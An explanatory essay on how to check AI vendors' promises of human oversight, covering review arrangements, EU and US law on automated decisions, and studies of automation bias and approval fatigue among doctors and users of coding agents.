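# Promises of human oversight by AI vendors, and how to check them

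## What a vendor promises when it promises human oversight

Banks, hospitals, insurers, employers and armed forces use AI to help decide who gets a loan, a bed, a payout or an interview, and whom to treat as a threat. Most of this software is decision support, which means it produces a score, flag, ranking, draft or recommendation that a person should weigh before a decision takes effect. The vendor (the "provider" in EU law) is the company that builds or sells the software, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on real cases. The reviewer, usually an employee of the deployer, examines an output and may accept, change or reject it. Vendors commonly make oversight claims, which assure buyers and the public that humans review, control or make the decisions the software informs. Two oversight claims that sound alike can commit vendors to very different things.

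ZeroEyes sells software that searches security-camera video for guns and other threats. On its home page, *Human-Verified Threat Detection*, the company promises that every detection is "reviewed by trained analysts" before an alert goes out. The analysts work for ZeroEyes in its own operations centre, so the company is promising the work of its own staff. They review only what the software flags, which is a very small fraction of the video. By ZeroEyes' own count, the software analysed more than 7 trillion frames in the first ten months of 2026, and customers received 4,659 notifications. The analysts can screen out false alarms, but they never see a gun that the software fails to flag.

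ConveYour, which sells software with AI features for employment and other uses, promises that users should be able to "disregard or override" an AI suggestion. It leaves the customer to decide which staff may use the product and how they review its outputs. The promise covers the ability to reject suggestions, which staff have even if they never use it.

Anthropic makes the Claude models, on which other companies build products, and requires users to have a person review some of the models' output. Under its *Usage Policy*, "a qualified person must meaningfully review" any recommendation about an individual in listed areas, including credit, insurance, hiring and medical treatment. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and must review it before anyone relies on it. Anthropic can warn, throttle or cut off a user who ignores the rule. This version of the policy takes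 effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a summary of the changes by the law firm Marks & Clerk.

A vendor can also disclaim the decision. *Trust by Design*, from the personnel-software company Workday, states that "Workday AI does not make hiring decisions" and that customers "retain full control and human oversight". Workday wrote this partly in answer to a lawsuit in which four people allege that its tools discriminate against job applicants. It calls the allegations false, and reported that as of January 2026 the court had made no substantive findings against it. The statement describes what the software does not do and who is responsible, but it does not commit anyone to review anything. Elsewhere on its site Workday says "We put humans at the helm of all decisions", which sounds like something Workday does, though by its own account its customers do it.

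### One head scan, from input to decision

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight and works through the example of a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in the brain. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science.

A patient has a CT scan of the head. The images go to the hospital's archive and then to the AI tool, which prepares them, estimates the probability of a haemorrhage and highlights suspicious regions. The tool may also move the scan up the radiologist's worklist and draft some of the report. The radiologist opens the scan, compares the highlighted regions with the images, the patient's history and any earlier scans, and signs a report that emergency doctors and neurosurgeons act on.

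People can step in at several points. Someone can repeat a blurred scan before the software gets it. The radiologist can ignore the flag, look again, ask a colleague for a second opinion, rewrite the draft, or alert the surgeons at once. Weeks later, a senior radiologist who audits past diagnoses may notice that the tool keeps missing one kind of bleed. The hospital can then restrict the tool to certain patients or suspend it.

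If the tool wrongly rates a scan as normal, that scan waits in the worklist behind the flagged ones. The radiologist can reorder the list but has no reason to, because she has not opened the scan yet. So a vendor could truthfully say that a radiologist makes every diagnosis, even if a ranking that nobody reviewed delayed the patient's.

### Approving, watching and setting rules

Deployers usually arrange oversight in one of three ways, and many combine them.

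Vendors tend to use the term "human in the loop" when a person approves each output before it takes effect. In an example from Oracle's white paper *Developing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2026), the AI drafts a discharge summary, and "a clinician must review and approve the content" before it enters the medical record. Such review is expensive because the work grows with the number of outputs.

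Under the second arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Anthropic, for example, requires that a qualified person be able to observe machinery its models control and stop it at any time. Gaube and colleagues describe an automated insulin pump whose wearer follows the glucose readings and can override a dose or turn the automation off. The system doesn't wait for approval, so it continues whether the person agrees with an action or is too distracted to notice it. Gaube and colleagues also point out that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring.

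People can also set the rules in advance and review the overall results afterwards. Oracle describes performance thresholds that trigger a review, retraining or other correction, for instance when it monitors the accuracy of a model that helps with hospital billing codes. With this kind of oversight, people may never look at a given case, but they can find faults that show up only in the overall results. A radiologist who reads one scan at a time will probably never find out that a tool misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another.

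Whether a decision needs human review can depend on its outcome. Anthropic exempts some decisions that are wholly favourable to the individual, such as paying an insurance claim in full, from its review requirement. An insurer that wants to pay less than the full claim still needs a human reviewer.

A vendor and a reader can understand the same promise of human oversight differently. Medecision, which sells software to health plans and care providers, says it "ensures that humans are always in the front seat" and advertises "three tiers of human review and oversight". It presents the tiers as part of its programme for governing AI, along with risk ratings, paperwork for new tools and monitoring after launch. This is oversight of the software as a whole, and it may be very good. But a patient might think it means three people review her file, when all three tiers could be in place without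 anyone reading it.

### What counts as oversight, and as good oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when an organisation uses an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because the activity is deliberate, someone has to assign the job and train the person who does it. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a hospital cannot prove that its oversight works just by showing that a radiologist was present.

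The same framework has three levels of effectiveness, from easiest to hardest to achieve. The first is handover, where a person takes over because the software has failed or reached the limits of its competence. For example, a radiologist reads a scan unaided because the tool cannot process it. The second is error detection, where the tool gives a plausible wrong answer and the radiologist has to notice the error and decide whether to override it. The third is synergy, which at its fullest means that the radiologist and the tool together do better than either would alone.

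Some invented numbers show why catching errors is not enough for synergy. Suppose the tool is wrong on 50 scans in every 1,000, and the radiologist corrects 30 of those 50. That sounds useful. But suppose she also overrules the tool on 40 of the 950 scans that it got right. The hospital now has 20 + 40 = 60 wrong results, ten more than if nobody had reviewed anything. In general, if *e* is the tool's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes, the error rate after review is

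*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*,

and review lowers the error rate only if *ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*. With the figures above, *f* has to stay below about 3.2%, and hers is 4.2%. The more accurate the tool, the less room she has for mistaken corrections. (This counts all errors alike. A missed bleed is usually worse than a false alarm, so a hospital might reasonably accept more of the second to avoid the first.) And even a reviewer who passes this test has only improved on the tool; for full synergy the pair must also beat the radiologist working alone.

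ZeroEyes is promising error detection, for one kind of error. The statements from ConveYour and Workday fit any of the three levels, or none.

Two failings in particular can make human review worthless even with a reviewer in place. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, and it affects experienced professionals too. Rubber-stamping is approving a case without examining it. A radiologist might side with the tool despite what the scan shows, or sign the report without looking at the scan, and the signature would be the same in either case.

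The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision is in effect automated if the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. One of its examples is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. Where people rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS says deployers should presume that the system is deciding and organise their oversight accordingly.

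### Three ways a promise can fail

A vendor has integrity, as the term is used here, if its product and contracts match what it says, and if it keeps its word even when doing so is to its disadvantage. Vendors can fail at this in different ways, which call for different checks.

A vendor's claim about human oversight may be false. On the page about its operations centre, ZeroEyes advertises that "Human verification ensures zero false positives". This claim has the merit of being definite enough to check, since one false alarm sent to one school would refute it. On its home page, ZeroEyes claims only that the analysts are "cutting false alarms", which is much easier to achieve.

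A vendor's claim of human oversight may also be true but empty. Medecision, for example, lists among its aims ensuring that "no adverse determinations are made based solely on AI". If a nurse clicks "confirm" on forty denials in a minute, then none of them is literally based solely on AI. Medecision's customers may do nothing of the kind, but the word "solely" would allow it. A vendor can also truthfully say that staff can override its system, even if they have no time to press the override button.

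Finally, a vendor may make a true claim and later drop it, perhaps because a large customer objects or a rival sells the same thing more cheaply without the reviewers. No test of today's product can rule this out. A vendor can also change a promise's scope without acting in bad faith. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 *Usage policy update* that its requirements for high-risk uses, including human review, applied when outputs were consumer-facing and not in dealings between businesses. It called this a clarification. Under Anthropic's current policy, the requirements depend instead on whether the recommendation concerns an individual in one of the listed areas, which include ranking job candidates. That looks like a wider promise than the 2025 one, apart from the exemption for favourable decisions. Still, buyers who relied on the earlier wording were promised something different from buyers who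 rely on the current one.

### The vendor promises, the deployer delivers

The hospital, not Oracle, has to supply the clinician who "must review and approve" the discharge summary, and give that clinician enough time to read the draft. Oracle also warns at the front of its white paper that the document "should not be relied upon in making purchasing decisions" and cannot become part of any contract. Software companies routinely attach such disclaimers, and the approval step may work exactly as described. But a hospital that chose the product because of that step would need the promise in another document.

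The main difficulty with oversight claims is that a vendor controls only some of what makes oversight effective. The European Data Protection Supervisor takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, the information to judge the output, the agency to override it, and the intention to reduce the risk. A vendor can build the first into its product and supply much of the second. The other two depend mostly on how many cases the deployer gives each reviewer, what it rewards, and how it treats reviewers who disagree with the machine too often.

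A statement that humans can override an algorithm, or are responsible for checking its output, can be true even when the oversight is poor. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. According to the EDPS, some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer generated debt notices by comparing welfare recipients' reported income with tax records. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

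Adding more overseers does not necessarily improve oversight. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them, since each could assume the other was checking.

The same software, sold with the same honest promise of human oversight, can be under real human control at one hospital and effectively run by itself at another. The vendor can help keep people in control by designing a screen that shows the evidence before the recommendation, logging what reviewers do, or writing minimum staffing into the contract. It can also employ the reviewers itself, as ZeroEyes does for the alerts it sells to schools. Whether the promise holds then depends on the vendor's own staffing and targets, in an operations centre that the school does not run.

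## Turning the promise into claims that can be checked

The promise that "a human is always in the loop" doesn't specify a person, a kind of case or a result, so hardly any evidence could refute it. A buyer can learn more by asking who reviews, which cases they review, what information they have, how much time they get, what authority they have, what incentives they face, and how their review affects errors. A record or test could contradict each answer.

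| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Job titles, qualifications, training records | The deployer, or the vendor if it employs the reviewers |
| Which cases? | The rule that sends cases to review; a count of outputs that took effect without it | Deployer and vendor |
| With what information? | The screen as reviewers see it; a log of the files they opened | Vendor for the screen and log, deployer for the files |
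| In how much time? | Cases per reviewer per day; time between opening and deciding | Vendor's logs, deployer's staff rota |
| With what authority? | Written permission to change an output alone; past cases in which someone did | Deployer |
| Under what incentives? | Targets, appraisal rules, bonus schemes | Deployer, and the reviewers themselves |
| With what effect on errors? | Results on cases whose right answer is known independently | Often nobody, until someone runs a test |

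Vendors often hold more of this evidence than buyers expect, because their software may well record when a reviewer opened a case and what she clicked. The deployer holds the reviewers' targets and appraisal rules, and may be reluctant to show them. The person whose loan or benefit is at stake usually has only the decision letter.

Gaube and colleagues provide a longer template for the same job. An organisation uses it to describe its overseers' skills, authority, duties and priorities, how often they monitor the system, how they decide and what they can do about a problem. Completing it is a good way to find gaps, but somebody still has to check that the description is accurate. For information alone, the framework separates whether a relevant cue is available to the reviewer, whether she notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. A screenshot can show that a patient's earlier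 scan was one click away, but a test is needed to show that radiologists open it and understand what they find.

Claims about authority need similar care. A written policy can allow an officer to change a recommendation, but few officers will if changing it takes a two-page justification and accepting it takes one click. Gaube and colleagues therefore look at the effort and drawbacks of intervening, as well as whether it is permitted.

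Most of the questions are about the conditions under which review might work, and only the last is about whether it does. A vendor's good answers about staff, time and authority give a buyer reason to expect fewer errors, but they don't show that there are fewer.

### Laws that require a reviewer

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring, deciding eligibility for public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. It divides responsibility for human oversight between the vendor and the deployer.

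*Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires a vendor to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The vendor can build the necessary measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest requirement because a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still have it.

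Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers in just one case. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

*Article 26*, also in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must follow the vendor's instructions for use, monitor the system, and suspend it and report if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, so a claimant who discovers a mistake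 after eight months may find that the record of her review is gone. They must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them.

Of the seven questions, the two articles deal well with who reviews, with what information and with what authority. They set no minimum review time, no rule about targets and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A regulator could argue, perhaps successfully, that an officer with forty seconds per case lacks the "necessary support", but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The vendor can narrow the gap through its instructions for use. Writing "allow twenty minutes per refusal" there does much more than writing "human-centred" on its website, because deployers must follow the instructions.

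Official checking could easily stop at the conditions for oversight. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) translate the Act's requirements into activities an assessor can carry out. They distinguish controls, which concern procedures and safeguards, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. The seven activities they list for human oversight, such as confirming that an operator can take over and that logs are tamper-evident, are all controls, whereas those for robustness include stress tests and simulated attacks. An assessor could tick every item on the oversight list without finding out whether any reviewer had ever caught a mistake. They do not claim that their mapping is exhaustive, so an assessor can add a test.

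None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the core requirements did not change. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* adds that the new dates hold whether or not the official technical standards are ready.

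Most of the standards for the AI Act are unfinished. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. So a vendor that advertises "AI Act-compliant human oversight" today is claiming to meet a duty that does not bind it yet and a standard that the standards bodies have not finished.

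Several American states already require a human decision when health insurers deny medical care, but the laws' wording differs in ways that matter. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own clinical history. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment. Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, prohibits insurers from using an algorithm as the *sole* basis for a denial.

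A nurse who confirms forty denials in a minute would break California's rule, but the insurer could argue that Nebraska's wording allows it. California's law covers who decides and on what information, and Arizona's also addresses independence. None of the three sets a minimum time per case, so a physician who spends eight seconds on a file could claim to have considered it. These laws also don't protect many patients, because state insurance law generally doesn't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work.

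### What a company gains by having a human decide

Some other laws apply only, or mainly, when no human makes the decision. A company whose staff make the decision avoids duties that would cost it money, so companies have a reason to claim that their staff decide even when the staff do very little.

The clearest example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of a loan can. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must also offer human intervention and a chance to contest the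 result. If a bank's employees really make the decision, Article 22's requirements do not apply.

A reviewer's signature does not show that the reviewer really made the decision. Guidelines issued by European data protection authorities in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Suppose a loan officer can reject the software's recommendation but sees only a score of 412 and a red label. She has the authority but nothing else to consider, so the decision is still, in effect, solely automated. If she also sees the applicant's income, debts and explanation of a missed payment, and weighs them, Article 22 probably no longer applies. The bank's written procedure cannot establish whether she weighs them in her daily work.

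In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended this reasoning to the company that supplies the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then turned down. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that it only supplied information while lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants might get no explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would have no duty to do so. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

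After SCHUFA, a vendor of scores cannot rely on the mere presence of a loan officer at the bank that uses them. If the bank follows the score 99 times in 100, that figure is evidence against the vendor, even though the vendor may never have seen it. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including Article 22, in November 2025, and Paul, Weiss reported in July 2026 that the changes were still going through a separate legislative process.

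California's privacy regulator has written a similar test into its regulations on automated decision-making, which have been in force since January 2026. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A decision falls outside their scope if a person involved in it knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business without such a person must notify people, let them opt out in many cases, and explain the decision on request. As adopted, the regulations give businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties. The test is specific about information and authority but, like the AI Act, doesn't cover time, incentives or errors.

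Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system everywhere, even within California. Since October 2025, the state's employment-discrimination regulations have also covered systems that only facilitate a human decision, so an employer cannot avoid them by adding a reviewer. Whether New York City's law on hiring tools applies depends on how heavily an employer relies on the output.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a test of a different kind. Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients is normally a medical device, and the FDA may require evidence before a vendor can sell it. In 2016 Congress excluded decision support that meets four conditions:

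- it does not analyse medical images or signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline;
- it gives recommendations to a health professional;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the lab results and guideline behind the suggestion might qualify for an exemption from the FDA's device rules. The tool that looks for bleeding in head scans cannot, because it analyses images, however carefully the radiologist checks it. Under the FDA's previous guidance, software that offered one recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. In January 2026, the FDA said that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate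 and the product meets the other conditions. Urgency still counts against an exemption, since a doctor in an emergency may have no time to review the recommendation.

The FDA's condition requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation. A vendor can meet it with a well-designed screen even if no doctor reads past the first line. That is defensible as a rule about products, because the vendor controls the screen but not whether doctors read it. However, a hospital should not take "exempt from FDA review because clinicians can check the basis" to mean that clinicians do check it. If anything, the hospital has more to check itself, because the FDA has not examined the product.

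### Why a reviewer does not get a product out of the AI Act

The AI Act mostly works differently. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a vendor cannot take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", because a human reviewer does not change what the system is for. As of September 2026, the Commission's web page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described the guidelines as a draft.

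*Article 6*, again in the European Commission's text, exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence decisions. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or prepare for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people, which roughly means using their data to evaluate them as individuals, stays high-risk in any case.

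Human involvement can help to show that a system fits one of these descriptions, but the order of the work matters. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a law-firm reading of the draft, gives one example of an exempt system, software that refines a promotion evaluation after a manager has drafted it and flags wording that may be biased. By then the manager has already made the judgement. If the software drafted the evaluation and the manager approved it, there would still be "a human in the loop", but this ground for exemption would no longer apply.

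Small differences in what software does can determine whether it is exempt or high-risk. Software that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications may be exempt, but if it works out the necessary qualifications itself, it is performing more than a narrow procedural task. Software that extracts information from CVs is among the exempt examples, while software that ranks the candidates is high-risk.

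A vendor cannot avoid this by dividing its product into parts that look harmless, because the European Commission would assess the combined system. Paul, Weiss notes that a general ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's documentation or marketing makes such uses feasible and foreseeable. A vendor that claims the exemption does its own assessment, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. A buyer can ask to see the assessment and, once the database is available, look for the registration.

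A buyer who is told that humans make the decisions can ask which legal duty the vendor or deployer would face if humans didn't. The answer shows who benefits from the claim, though it doesn't prove the claim false, and it sometimes reveals a contradiction. If a company tells a regulator that its staff consider every case in full, but tells customers that its software cuts a thirty-minute assessment to three minutes, its staff have at most three minutes to consider each case.

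### One promise, rewritten

As an invented example, a city benefits office uses software to recommend whether to approve, reduce, refuse or stop housing benefit. The vendor's brochure promises that a human is always in the loop. The tool would be on the EU's high-risk list, and because it evaluates individuals it would almost certainly involve profiling, so the exemption would not apply. A checkable version of the promise might read as follows.

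> Before the office refuses, reduces or stops a benefit on the software's recommendation, a trained benefits officer reads the claimant's documents and writes down the reasons for the decision. No officer receives more than 18 of these cases a day, which allows 20 minutes for each. Officers see the documents before the recommendation and can change the recommendation without a manager's approval. Neither their overrides nor their speed counts in their appraisals. Every quarter the office tests officers on cases with known answers. They must correct at least 80% of the software's wrong recommendations to refuse, reduce or stop a benefit, and wrongly change at most 5% of the correct ones. The software may act without an officer's review only to approve a claim in full, or to stop a benefit when the civil registry reports the claimant's death. Officers later check a random 2% of the full approvals.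 Maria Keller, head of benefit decisions, is responsible for this commitment and publishes the results each quarter. If officers miss either target, she turns off the software's recommendations to refuse, reduce or stop benefits within five working days.

The numbers are made up, and another office might reasonably choose others. But with specific numbers, an outsider can test part of the promise by arithmetic. Suppose the software recommends 12,000 refusals, reductions and stops a year. At 20 minutes each, they take 4,000 hours to review. An officer who reviews for six hours a day on 200 days a year supplies 1,200 hours, so the office needs four officers. If it employs two, they have at most 12 minutes per case, and an outsider can tell that the promise is false without examining any decisions.

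We can also calculate what the promise would achieve if the office kept it. Suppose 10% of the 12,000 recommendations, or 1,200, are wrong. Officers who just meet the targets would correct 960 of these and leave 240. They would also wrongly change 5% of the 10,800 correct recommendations, or 540. Total errors would fall from 1,200 to 780, with 240 people wrongly losing money and 540 getting money they aren't entitled to. The city may well think this a good trade, but it should know that it is making it. Vendors may prefer the vaguer version of the promise because it lets them avoid advertising 240 wrongful decisions a year.

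The exceptions deserve as much scrutiny as the rule. When the software approves a claim by itself, a mistake can still hurt the claimant if the office later demands the money back, so officers check a sample of these approvals. Registries occasionally record a living person as dead, so the second exception needs a quick way to restore payments.

The office has to make part of this commitment itself, because the vendor can promise only that the screen shows the documents first, that the log records what officers open and change, and that the office can switch the recommendations off.

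The obvious objection is that precision invites box-ticking. If the office required twenty minutes per file, officers could leave files open while they did something else, and they could paste the same reasons into every refusal. Managers might focus on whatever the commitment counts and neglect the rest. A target of 80% could also discourage people from trying for 90%. And a court can apply a vague word such as "meaningful" to tricks that nobody foresaw, while a company that has met a precise number can claim to have done its duty.

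This is partly right, and it affects how the commitment should be written. The version above caps the daily caseload instead of setting a minimum time per case, because a reviewer could meet a minimum by idling. The commitment should also add to the general legal standard rather than replace it, so that an office that met its numbers using copied-and-pasted reasons could still be in breach.

Vague promises also allow box-ticking. When organisations have to document human oversight under the AI Act, teams "point to an organizational chart" and assume that is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Such a chart is less informative than a caseload. The error target is especially hard to meet without real review, because an officer who pastes in her reasons and reads nothing will miss the wrong recommendations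 in the quarterly test, unless she can tell which cases are tests.

The objection is stronger where nobody can say what the right answer was. Housing benefit has written rules, so a panel can usually agree on whether a refusal was wrong. An employer that ranks job applicants rarely finds out how the rejected ones would have performed, so it cannot honestly promise that its reviewers catch 80% of the bad rankings. It can still make commitments about reviewers' caseloads, information and authority, and test whether they catch plain factual mistakes, such as a degree that the software overlooked.

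## Why a reviewer who is present can still miss errors

The officers in the hypothetical benefits office had to correct at least 80% of the software's wrong recommendations. When researchers deliberately give professionals wrong advice from a computer, they often correct far less than 80% of it, and carelessness is only part of the reason.

### Following wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model (software that generates text). Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning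 Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given the altered ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors didn't have to use the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Those averages cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the gap between them on the other three was about 28 points. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without advice, so some of that gap may exist because the second group lacked correct advice, not because the errors misled it.

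*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compares doctors' answers before and after they saw an AI's answer, which separates the errors they made alone from the right answers they gave up. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answer of CORA, an AI assistant that links its answers to medical sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

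So these doctors were not following the machine blindly. Many of them looked at the evidence and misjudged it. That is awkward for any promise that users can check the basis for a recommendation, including the FDA's condition for exempt software, because a link to a source may make a wrong answer more convincing. (The numbers are small. A doctor who already leaned towards CORA's answer may also have judged its sources more kindly, so the links may not have caused the whole difference.)

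An older experiment found a much larger effect. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. However, the researchers had made up the suggestions, and a hospital would probably not keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

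Some results are more reassuring. In a test run by the developers of an AI model for lung pathology, pathologists made diagnoses with and without its help. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and that pathologists were misled into adopting its error in only 12, by a strict definition. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found that specialists' notes looked much the same whether or not the chatbot had assisted. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying its output, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a mistake in it.

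### When errors are rare

Suppose an AI agent (software that carries out a task over many steps) asks a user to approve 1,000 commands, one of which is dangerous. If she approves them all without reading them, she is right 999 times, and nothing warns her that she has stopped checking until the dangerous command runs.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take a similar step. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic says users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97% figure doesn't prove this, since most commands are harmless and users ought to approve them.

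Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most approvals with an automated check. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake had no consequences for them. Low stakes could explain why they caught so few commands, but not why they caught fewer later on, when the stakes were the same. That drop may have another explanation, since the people who get through fifty requests may simply be those who click faster. The automated check blocked 89% of the same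 commands. Testers caught only six that it missed, so adding these reviewers to the check would have raised the total from 937 to 943. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for harmless commands that the check blocked, which a buyer would also want to know.

The lung pathologists seem to contradict this, since they too saw few errors but were rarely misled by them. This may be because a pathologist has to produce a diagnosis, while a programmer only has to permit a command. It is easier to stay alert when the work requires some thought. Passive supervision can fail in driving too. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object.

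### Too little time, and an answer already on the screen

People are especially likely to accept automated advice unchecked when they have a lot else to think about. Parasuraman and Manzey found this in 2010, when they reviewed research on automation in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts, they explained automation bias largely by how people divide their attention.

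Deployers often buy decision support to save time, but reviewers may need that time to benefit from it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues (2025) in which physicians with GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks than physicians without it, but took longer. If a hospital had kept their appointments at the old length, some of that gain might have disappeared. More time isn't a complete remedy, however, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case.

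Whether reviewers see the software's answer before or after the evidence may also matter. People stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring, so they are more likely to agree with software if they see its answer before forming their own. A loan officer who sees "high risk" before reading a file may treat a missed payment as confirmation. If she had read the file first, she might have noticed that the applicant was in hospital that month.

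The obvious remedy is to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own view, but the evidence for it is mixed. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The dermatologists who used CORA recorded their answers before seeing its answer, and still gave up 17 of 48 correct ones. Recording a view first at least shows when reviewers changed their minds after seeing the recommendation, but it takes up most of the time that the software was supposed to save.

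### Losing the skill to disagree

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the task they are least able to practise. Engineers automate the routine work and ask operators to watch for trouble and take over when the machine fails. But the routine work kept operators skilled and aware of what was going on. They now have less practice, yet need more skill than before because the cases that reach them are the hard ones.

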